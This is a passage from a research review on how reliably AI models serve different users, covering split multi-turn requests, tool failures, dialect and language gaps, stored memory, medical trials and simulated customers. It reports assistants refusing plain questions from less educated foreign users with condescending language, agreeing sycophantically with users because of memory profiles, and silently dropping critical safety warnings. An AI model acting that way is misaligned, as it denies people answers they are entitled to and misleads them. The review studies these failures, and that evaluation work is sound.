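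When the assistant can search documents, much of the damage comes from splitting and rewording the question, rather than from sending the pieces in separate messages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that each require several facts, and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when each search used all of the user's messages so far. On average across seven search methods, quality fell by 5.8 points when the reworded pieces were listed in one message, and by 0.6 points less when they were sent one at a time.

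That small gain combines two larger, opposing effects. An assistant that searches after every message has more chances to find the evidence, but it also has to combine facts that arrived at different times. Even when assistants found all the supporting documents in both the single-message and split versions, they scored 11.6 points lower on the split version. The gap between good and bad runs also grew by 47%. The loss ranged from 5.4 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest scorer, to 0.7 for Gemma-4-31B.

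Other benchmarks record lower scores later in a conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, every model did worse after the first question. Neither benchmark isolates the cause, because the later requests differ from the first ones and may be harder.

### Agents whose tools fail

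An agent can also fail because one of its tools fails. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents by repeating the task, rewording the request and making the tools fail. One task was to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris. A program checked the final reservation, so the agent could make it using any sequence of steps. The rewordings included synonyms, new date formats, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The faults affected about one tool call in six and included timeouts, truncated replies and limits on how often the agent could use a tool.

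Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 tasks, with two runs in each combination of conditions. Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%, and it cost 82 times as much to run as Gemini.

The design is more useful than the numbers, which come from only 20 tasks. Limits on tool use appeared to be the most harmful fault, with a success rate of 93.8% compared with 98.8% for timeouts, but that is a difference of four runs in 80. Gupta also reports exactly the same losses from tool faults as from rewording, 7.5 points for one agent design and 10 for the other, so one pair of figures may be a mistake. (Rabanser and colleagues also used paraphrases and tool faults, with many more models.)

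### How often users write like this

Because researchers choose the variants, these experiments don't measure how often users produce them. For example, GPT-5.4's nine-point loss when run without reasoning applies only to messages with a typing error in every tenth word. Other variation, such as a user's language or dialect, can affect every message that user sends.

Split requests are probably common. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of public chat logs in which many requests lacked details, with minor and severe omissions equally frequent. Their simulated user is less typical because it sends information in very small pieces, always supplies everything in the end and never changes the request.

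Laban and colleagues think the losses are larger in real conversations, because those are messier than simulated ones. But the losses could be smaller for some users, because a person who sees the assistant make a wrong assumption can point it out, while the simulated user mostly supplies the next detail. Finding out which is true requires tests with real people.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to restate the whole request. Laban and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on four kinds of task.

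| How GPT-4o received the request | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 |

Restating all the requirements at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the loss, but the restatement also told the assistant that its previous answers were incorrect, which a real user may not know. Putting the same requirements in a new conversation would recover nearly all of the loss, because the new conversation would not contain the assistant's earlier answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the assistant collect their requirements into one instruction and then start a new conversation with it. This takes extra time, and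 the user has to realise that something has gone wrong.

A provider could instead remove the assistant's old answers automatically. Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points. Scores rose 22 points on tasks that required tool commands but fell 13 points on programming tasks, presumably because the earlier code was useful. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the change corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers and made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong.

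Simpler measures did little for split conversations. Warning the model that details might arrive gradually improved performance by about 1%. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the full instruction at once, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in split conversations. A small difference in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation.

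For assistants that search documents, Handa and Azad found that repeating the earlier details could eliminate the loss, but only with search methods that were already fairly insensitive to rewording. They also found that letting the model plan its own series of searches cut the loss to about 6%, but this method needed many more model calls and had the second-lowest overall score of any search method.

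Typing errors seem harder to fix. Zhu and colleagues tried spell-checking, asking the model to repair the question first, and using a stronger model for the repair. None of these consistently recovered the lost accuracy.

Another option is to sample several answers and take the most common one, which multiplies the computation by the number of answers. On a yes-or-no question that an assistant gets right in 70% of independent runs, the majority answer from three runs is right 78% of the time, and the majority answer from five runs is right 84% of the time. If the assistant is right in only 40% of runs, taking the majority of three lowers the rate to 35%. Voting also doesn't help when a question's wording misleads every run in the same way, and it is difficult to apply to a long report or a program, where no two answers are identical.

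Developers can also train models to handle split requests. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) had each model learn from its own answers to requests given in full, so that it would respond similarly when the same information arrived in pieces. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance and kept most of their ability on ordinary requests. Users would not have to change how they write, but only someone with access to a model's weights can train it this way. The models tested were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

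## Tests that change who is asking

Some differences between users are present in every request they send, such as writing in Yorùbá or having a note stored by the assistant that they find numbers difficult. Researchers measure the effect of such differences with a paired audit, in which they send an assistant the same request from users who differ in one respect and compare the accuracy, refusals and tone of the answers. The request can state the difference, as in "I'm a retired teacher from Lagos", or imply it through language, dialect or spelling.

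### A small paired audit

Suppose evaluators put the same 1,000 questions to an assistant three times, each time with a different introduction from the user.

| Stated user | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speaker | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Fluent second-language speaker | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Speaker with limited English | 82% | 8% | 10% |

The three groups' average accuracy is 88%, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is 10 points, and the worst-served group gets 82%. If the groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the assistant's users, the average weighted by users is 91.2%, and a company that published only that figure would hide nearly all of the problem. How much weight each group should get is the moral choice discussed earlier. Most of the gap comes from refusals, so the assistant is mainly turning away people with limited English rather than misleading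 them. Refusals are the less harmful failure in the break-even model.

Because the questions are the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap, but chance still can. The 10 points might consist of 130 questions that the assistant got right only for the native speaker and 30 that it got right only for the speaker with limited English. As with reworded prompts, repeating the original run helps to show how much of the difference is chance. If a second run of the native speaker's version gains 30 correct answers and loses 30, something other than chance must explain the other 100.

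### Stated education and nationality

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The table shows accuracy on the science questions in the part of the study that varied only the user's education and country.

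| Biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus performed far worse for the less educated Iranian user than for any other, while GPT-4 performed about the same for everyone. Comparing scores with and without a biography can mislead, so it is fairer to compare one biography with another. Llama 3, for example, lost 21 points even when the biography described a highly educated American, so most of its loss came from having any biography in the prompt.

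Across the study, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It wouldn't tell one villager when ovulation usually occurs, though it answered correctly when the question came without a biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those to less educated users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. One introduces Alexei, who comes from a "small village in Russia" and writes in broken English about fishing and old cars. Claude answered one question about inflation with "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", which suggests it treated the biography as a role to play. That is still a failure, but it might not happen if the same facts came up naturally in conversation.

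All three models came out in 2023 or 2024. Newer evidence on stated identity is more limited but more reassuring. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open models and found that the user's stated identity changed answer length and pronoun choice but didn't weaken safety warnings.

### The way patients write

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether a patient's gender, tone and typing affect the medical advice that models give. They took about 200 patient messages, some from Reddit and some generated by GPT-4, and kept only cases where gender made no medical difference. They then altered each message in nine ways and checked whether the advice changed about managing the problem at home, visiting a doctor or using other medical resources.

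Dramatic language had the largest effect, raising the rate of changed advice about managing at home by 12.9 percentage points. Hesitant language raised it by 9.8 points, swapping the patient's gender by 7.8, typing errors by 7.0 and added exclamation marks by 6.8. Since the gender swap had only a slightly larger effect than added exclamation marks, much of its effect may come from a general sensitivity to any change in the text.

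The direction of the errors is better evidence of unequal service. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The men and women were different patients, so their cases may also have differed. Dramatic language also led the models to recommend less care, and errors from reduced care became more common.

The study used GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all now old. The smaller Llama model also rewrote the messages to change gender and tone, and may have altered some of the medical content.

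### Dialects of English

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes, even when nobody mentioned race. A paired audit tests whether models also give speakers of that dialect worse answers.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in maths, logic, algorithms and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. Accuracy was 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower in African American English for all 16 combinations of model and reasoning method. For example, when GPT-5.5 wrote out its reasoning, it got 91.1% of the problems right in Standard American English and 88.0% in African American English.

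The three-point difference means GPT-5.5 made about a third more errors. In the earlier example, where a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the break-even rate of 90% falls between the two scores. An assistant with these success rates would be only just worth using unchecked for one group and not worth using unchecked for the other.

The accuracy gap seems to come largely from what models learned during training, rather than from how they split text into fragments. Unfamiliar spellings break into more fragments, so Yang tested whether splitting caused the gap by making nine smaller models read every prompt one character at a time. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four. If training is the cause, users can't remove the gap with a spell-checker, and providers can't remove it just by changing how text is split.

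Dialect can also change how a model interprets a message. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models labeled social media posts, as positive or negative, in African American English and Standard English. To rule out translation errors, the researchers translated the Standard English versions back into African American English and kept only the posts whose label still matched the original's. Even then, 13% to 48% of posts got a different label in Standard English. A company that sorts complaints by mood could therefore put two customers with the same complaint in different queues.

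### The same questions in other languages

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports one model's accuracy on the same reading questions in 122 language varieties. The model got 97.2% right in English and 91.1% in the median variety. It scored at least 90% in 71 varieties but below 70% in ten. Its lowest score was 37.4%, in Nigerian Fulfulde, on questions where guessing would get 25%. The median is a good guide to the model's accuracy in most of the varieties, but it is far above the accuracy a Fulfulde speaker would get.

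Gaps are much smaller among languages with plenty of written text. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) used 25 questions from PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, which have official translations into 43 languages. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6% and GPT-5.1 95.7%. Claude's lowest score was 88.0%, in Greek, compared with 100% in English, a difference of only three questions. In Spanish, GPT-5.1 got 90.4% and Claude got 98.4%, so scores for individual languages are probably too noisy to rank.

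Tests like this may also measure the wrong thing. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sorted one Qwen model's errors on maths problems in 11 languages and concluded that they reflected reasoning, not command of the language. A model can solve a translated equation and still write clumsy or wrong Kazakh.

Language gaps also depend on which model people can afford. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests knowledge that teachers of early reading need. Models that run in the cloud averaged 91% in English and 79% in Kiswahili, while models small enough for a phone or tablet averaged 47% in English and 24% in Kiswahili. A school with cheap devices and no dependable internet connection would have to use the smaller models.

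### Language and local knowledge

Someone in Lagos who asks about Nigeria in Yorùbá could get a wrong answer because the model handles Yorùbá badly or because it lacks the information altogether. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *NaijaFacts*. They wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate, and asked each one about Nigeria, the UK and the US in five languages. The table shows average accuracy over eight models for two of the languages.

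| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the models' accuracy was 29 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK. Asking the Nigerian questions in Yorùbá instead of English lowered accuracy by 9 points. Language mattered more for questions about the UK and US, presumably because the models had learned more about those countries that they could fail to retrieve. Letting the models answer Yorùbá questions about Nigeria in English raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

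The strongest models have the same problem. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 answered 28% or 29% of questions about Nigeria correctly in English, and between 66% and 79% of those about the UK and US. A Nigerian who writes perfect English therefore gets much worse answers about their own country than a British person does about theirs. An audit that sent both of them the same question would miss this, because they want to know different things and so have different operational profiles, in the terms used earlier.

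The result does not show that models know little about Africa in general. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, their best model got 96% on culture and 98% on politics but only 26% on statistics. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 came from a single survey report, so a model that had learned it could have done very well. An assistant with web search could also look up most of these figures.

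### What an assistant remembers about its user

Most people don't describe themselves before every question, but assistants with memory save notes about users from past conversations and typically add them to the instructions for later ones. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory entries from ChatGPT users and sorted 2,899 of them into categories of health information, which include age and family circumstances as well as diagnoses.

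In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether stored user profiles change a model's understanding of other people's emotions. One question is how Kevin feels about an unexpected promotion, and the right answer doesn't depend on who the user is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.9% right with no profile, 80.1% when the profile described a wealthy and well-connected user, and 77.4% when it described a disadvantaged one. As with Llama 3 and the biographies, most of the drop came from having any profile. DeepSeek-R1 had a wider gap between the two profiles, at 81.6% and 76.6%. These models are all old now, and the test had only 33 questions after the researchers removed unsuitable ones.

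The strongest evidence on current models concerns what answers leave out. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday situations written by Claude Opus 5.5. In each, the user needs to hear two or three critical points. For example, a user whose memory file mentions an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and needs a warning about carbon monoxide. Only one line of memory changed between conditions. The table shows how often answers omitted at least one critical point.

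| Model | Neutral memory | "Prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the shortened answers that dropped a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing. The same line of memory also led models to make choices for the user. When the choice depended on personal priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers, while no model did so in more than 3% with neutral memory.

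The evidence is weaker when the assistant draws its own conclusions about the user. After a chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and bad with numbers, all five models usually saved this as a general trait. Four of them then omitted critical points on unrelated topics 5 to 14 percentage points more often. But when Cahyono compared these results with those after the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek. Much of the rest of the increase seems to come from having had an earlier conversation at all.

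Memory can also make an assistant agree with its user when it shouldn't (sycophancy). If it tells two people with opposite beliefs about a factual question that they are right, at least one of them gets a wrong answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that a one-paragraph profile matched to the test question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while a mismatched profile changed little. The effect isn't universal, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase from user context in GPT-5.1.

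Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much higher failure rates in *PersistBench*, with medians across 18 models of 53% for irrelevant memories intruding on answers and 97% for sycophancy. They built the test by searching for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, so ordinary users would not see these rates.

### Justified adaptation and unequal quality

Different answers to the same question aren't always a defect. If a tenant in Scotland and a tenant in Texas ask how much notice their landlord has to give, an assistant that gives both the same answer will mislead at least one. A child and a pharmacist who ask how a painkiller works should presumably get different explanations too.

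The argument for adapting answers to the user is that a correct answer is no use to someone who can't follow it. If reliability means doing what the user requires, giving everyone the same text can serve some people worse than others. People who ask for short answers are also entitled to get them, and an assistant that ignored its memory would fail at requests that need a stored fact, such as a dietary restriction. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 such requests. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of memory misuse, but Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at using memory when it was needed.

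The case against tailoring answers to the user is that users can't see what an assistant has left out. Someone who once asked for brevity because answers were long-winded did not agree to lose warnings about carbon monoxide. An assistant that uses education or dialect to guess what people can cope with may also misjudge the individual, and if it makes the same guess about everyone in a group, the whole group ends up less well informed. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) warns that such disparities reinforce social inequality.

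Separating the substance of an answer from its presentation resolves much of this disagreement. A sample instruction in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) lets a model personalise its framing and examples "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". Cahyono's answer keys make the idea measurable by listing the critical points for each question separately from the accurate details that are safe to drop. An answer can omit all of those details without counting as a failure.

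Short answers can still include critical information. With the preference for brevity in memory, Gemini told the user in one 23-word answer to keep the generator at a distance. In a harder test, where the user also asked for a simple answer, an instruction never to omit critical information cut the share of Gemini's answers with unannounced omissions from 54% to 5%. But the share missing a critical point fell only from 68% to 58%, so the instruction mostly led Gemini to add disclaimers rather than the missing information. Four of the five models restored more of the content when they had to list the critical points before seeing the user's profile.

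Some cases remain hard because a fact about the user can also be evidence about the problem. Gourabathina and colleagues treat tone as medically irrelevant, but a doctor might reasonably take a dramatic description of pain as a sign of its severity. Severe pain would justify more care, though, and the models recommended less. Refusing to explain ovulation to a villager who had asked a plain question can't be defended as adaptation either.

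Auditors can reduce these disputes by checking their questions in advance. Fang and colleagues had nine people review every question and removed any that at least 20% of the reviewers thought might have different right answers for different people. This removed nine questions from each of their two tests.

### Chance findings

Audits with many groups, models and tests produce many comparisons, and some will look significant by luck. With 40 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is about 87%.

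In one part of their study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared six highly educated users with a control, for three models and two sets of questions, which makes 36 comparisons. They marked results as significant at thresholds as loose as 10%. They would expect three or four such results by chance, and they found eight. In some of the eight, Claude did better for Chinese users than with no biography. The 26-point drop for the less educated Iranian is far too large to be due to chance, but a two-point difference in the same tables could easily be. Yang used a correction that makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

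Keeping only the questions that the assistant got right for one group can also exaggerate a gap. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which tested small and older models, reports drops of 7 to 20 points on one benchmark after keeping only the questions each model had answered correctly in Standard English. Suppose an assistant has an 80% chance of getting any question right in either dialect. On the questions it got right in Standard English, its score in that dialect is 100% because its wrong answers were removed, while its score in the other dialect is still about 80%. This creates an apparent 20-point penalty where none exists. It is safer to compare accuracy over all the questions.

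### Translation errors and invented users

A mistranslated question can make an assistant look worse in one language than it is. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes benchmarks whose translators handled questions and answer options separately, which left grammatical mismatches in languages such as Ukrainian. On the PISA questions, however, Sapenov and Savelka found that machine translation did no harm. Claude Opus 4.5 got 97.4% right with machine translations and 96.6% with the official ones. This result offers some reassurance about machine translation into widely written languages, but very little about translation into Fulfulde.

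Testing native speakers on the translated questions is a better check, because they should also get a broken question wrong. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared native speakers with older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. People did better than the models in nearly every language, so bad questions alone don't explain the models' errors.

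Invented users are harder to check. Researchers often have a language model write the personas, but *SimBench* (2025) found that models imitate specific demographic groups less accurately than general populations, and that accuracy drops most for groups defined by religious practice. The benchmark deliberately used questions on which groups disagree, so this is probably close to the worst case. *Back in Style* (2026) offers a partial test by checking whether a persona's conversations resemble one another more than they resemble those of other personas. A persona can pass by being distinctive without being realistic, so a caricature like Alexei would pass easily.

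Real users also respond to the answers they get. A person with limited English might rephrase a question, switch languages or ask a relative, any of which could narrow the gap that an audit measures. Or they might accept a wrong answer that a more confident user would have challenged, which would widen the gap.

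## Trials in which members of the public use an assistant

Randomised trials can capture what people leave out of a request and what they do with the answer, which an audit can't do because it gives the assistant fixed inputs. Researchers randomly assign people to use an assistant or something else, give every group the same tasks, and score their conclusions. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the assistant and not from the kind of people who choose to use one.

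### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could indicate. Participants worked through up to two scenarios. For each, they chose a healthcare service on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

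The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

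| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 47% | about 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The model users did not differ significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right action. The four groups together chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

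People with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The decision matters more for safety, because someone who goes to hospital with a bleed around the brain can get help even if they are wrong about the cause. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". However, more than half of the people in each group chose the wrong action.

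The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. A model that lists many conditions therefore has more chances of a match than the participants, who named 1.33 on average. The choice of action allowed only one answer, so it avoids this problem, and the gap there was much smaller.

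### Where the right answers were lost

Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants. Even when a conversation contained a relevant condition, no more than about half of the participants went on to name one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between messages like this and the orderly cases in medical benchmarks the "preformulation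 gap".

The models also made mistakes of their own. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

In the most extreme case, two people described to GPT-4o the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The second person had also written that the headache came on "suddenly", so this isn't purely a failure of robustness. But neither person could be expected to know how much that detail mattered, and a doctor would have asked about it.

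People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were right, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some did better, including one who noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it back to the right answer.

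### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers would save a lot of time if they could predict these results without recruiting anyone. Bean and colleagues first tried to predict them with 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores had little relation to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

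The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient in ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants' rates. Their choices were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

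Simulated patients only weakly indicated which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than another, real people using GPT-4o chose the right action about 10 points more often. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. Ten scenarios per model are too few to measure this relationship well, and the estimate for Llama 3 was 0.31 points among real people for each point among simulated patients, plus or minus 0.31. The trial is better evidence that simulated patients do too well on average than that they can't identify the difficult scenarios.

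### Objections to the trial

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the trial was published in February 2026. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. More medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, since the models already did that 95% of the time when tested without users. A newer model could still help by asking better questions and making fewer, clearer suggestions.

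The models' advice about what to do had more room for improvement, and newer products don't always give better advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on written cases. The service recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care.

The participants were also acting from a script, and they received £2.25 whatever they answered. Someone in real pain would presumably try harder, and could describe symptoms that weren't in the script. But a real patient may be frightened, and doesn't have a written summary of their symptoms to copy from. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

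A control group that can search the web is a demanding comparison. It is also the right one for deciding whether a chatbot is worth using, because the benefit B in the break-even model is the improvement over doing without the chatbot. The result applies less to people who have no good alternative, such as those who can't find reliable health information in their own language.

### Trials since then

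Newer trials suggest that assistants do better when they lead the conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms of their own. Participants were randomly assigned to a plain chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash or to one of four versions that interviewed them before suggesting five possible diagnoses. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average with the interviewing versions. It made no significant difference whether the questions came from a doctor's standard list or the model chose them.

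The suggestions were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors couldn't ask questions. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, about 9% of the total.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied people with an upcoming doctor's appointment. One group used a plain chatbot, and the others used an agent that gathered background, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. After using the agent, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after using the chatbot. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the agent's sessions as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the chatbot's.

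These figures come from a small and possibly unusual part of the original sample. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, but only 802 had a relevant conversation, and the survey covers about half of those conversations. Patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence of a good answer.

Another approach is to teach people how to use the assistant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, had 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, and gave half of them short video lessons first. Raters judged from the conversations how well people understood their health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people, but rural residents gained less than urban ones.

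People with medical training show the clearest benefit from using an assistant compared with having none. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students know which details matter and can judge the suggestions better than most people. The rarity of the disease may also have increased the benefit, because the students were unlikely to recognise it alone. Bean and colleagues used common conditions and say that results might differ for rare ones.

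| Trial | Comparison group | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | People using their usual sources | The person's own answer |
| Breda and colleagues | People using a plain chatbot | The assistant's list of diagnoses |
| Tan and colleagues | People using a plain chatbot | People's ratings of the experience and clinicians' ratings of the content |
| Li and colleagues | People using the same chatbot without lessons | The person's understanding, as judged from the conversation |
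| Rheumatology trial | Students without a language model | The student's own diagnosis |

The two Google trials, by Breda and Tan, don't contradict the Oxford result. Neither had a group without AI, and in both, the worst results came from the plain chatbot, which is closest to what the Oxford participants used. Breda and colleagues show that an interview can recover much of the information people leave out, but not whether people pick the right diagnosis from a list of five, the step where the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy.

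Outside medicine, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Although 75% of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o reported following its advice, their well-being did not improve.

Research on AI financial advice has so far examined the advice more than its users. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that AI advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, assuming people follow it. It also reports that the advice was better when the prompt stated assumptions about matters such as retirement age and the risk of losing a job, something ordinary users rarely do.

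### Simulated and real customers

Simulated users make agents look better in customer service too. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people playing the customer. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the 31 models tested as customers produced a higher success rate than people did.

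Real customers were terser and less polite than simulated ones. About 29% of the real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. A person might write that they need help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated customer often gives a full name, an email address and an order number at once. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' experiments did the opposite, revealing one detail at a time, so whether a simulation is too easy depends on its design. Making a simulation more realistic is also difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, its overall resemblance to them fell.

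People's judgments of whether the agent had succeeded often differed from the grading program's results. People judged 70.6% of the attempts the program marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The program may have been too strict, since τ-bench has known faults. But the customers couldn't see the database, so they may have missed errors such as a refund sent to the wrong card.

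Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks spread evenly from those a simulated customer never completed to those it always completed. The simulated customer's average success rate was therefore 50%, fairly close to the 45.2% for people in the US. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where the simulated customer always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it succeeded in three runs out of five.

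Some of this mismatch is probably due to chance. The researchers sorted the tasks using five runs of each, and a task with a 30% success rate has a 17% chance of failing all five. Even a perfect simulation would therefore seem to underestimate success on the tasks that failed all five runs.

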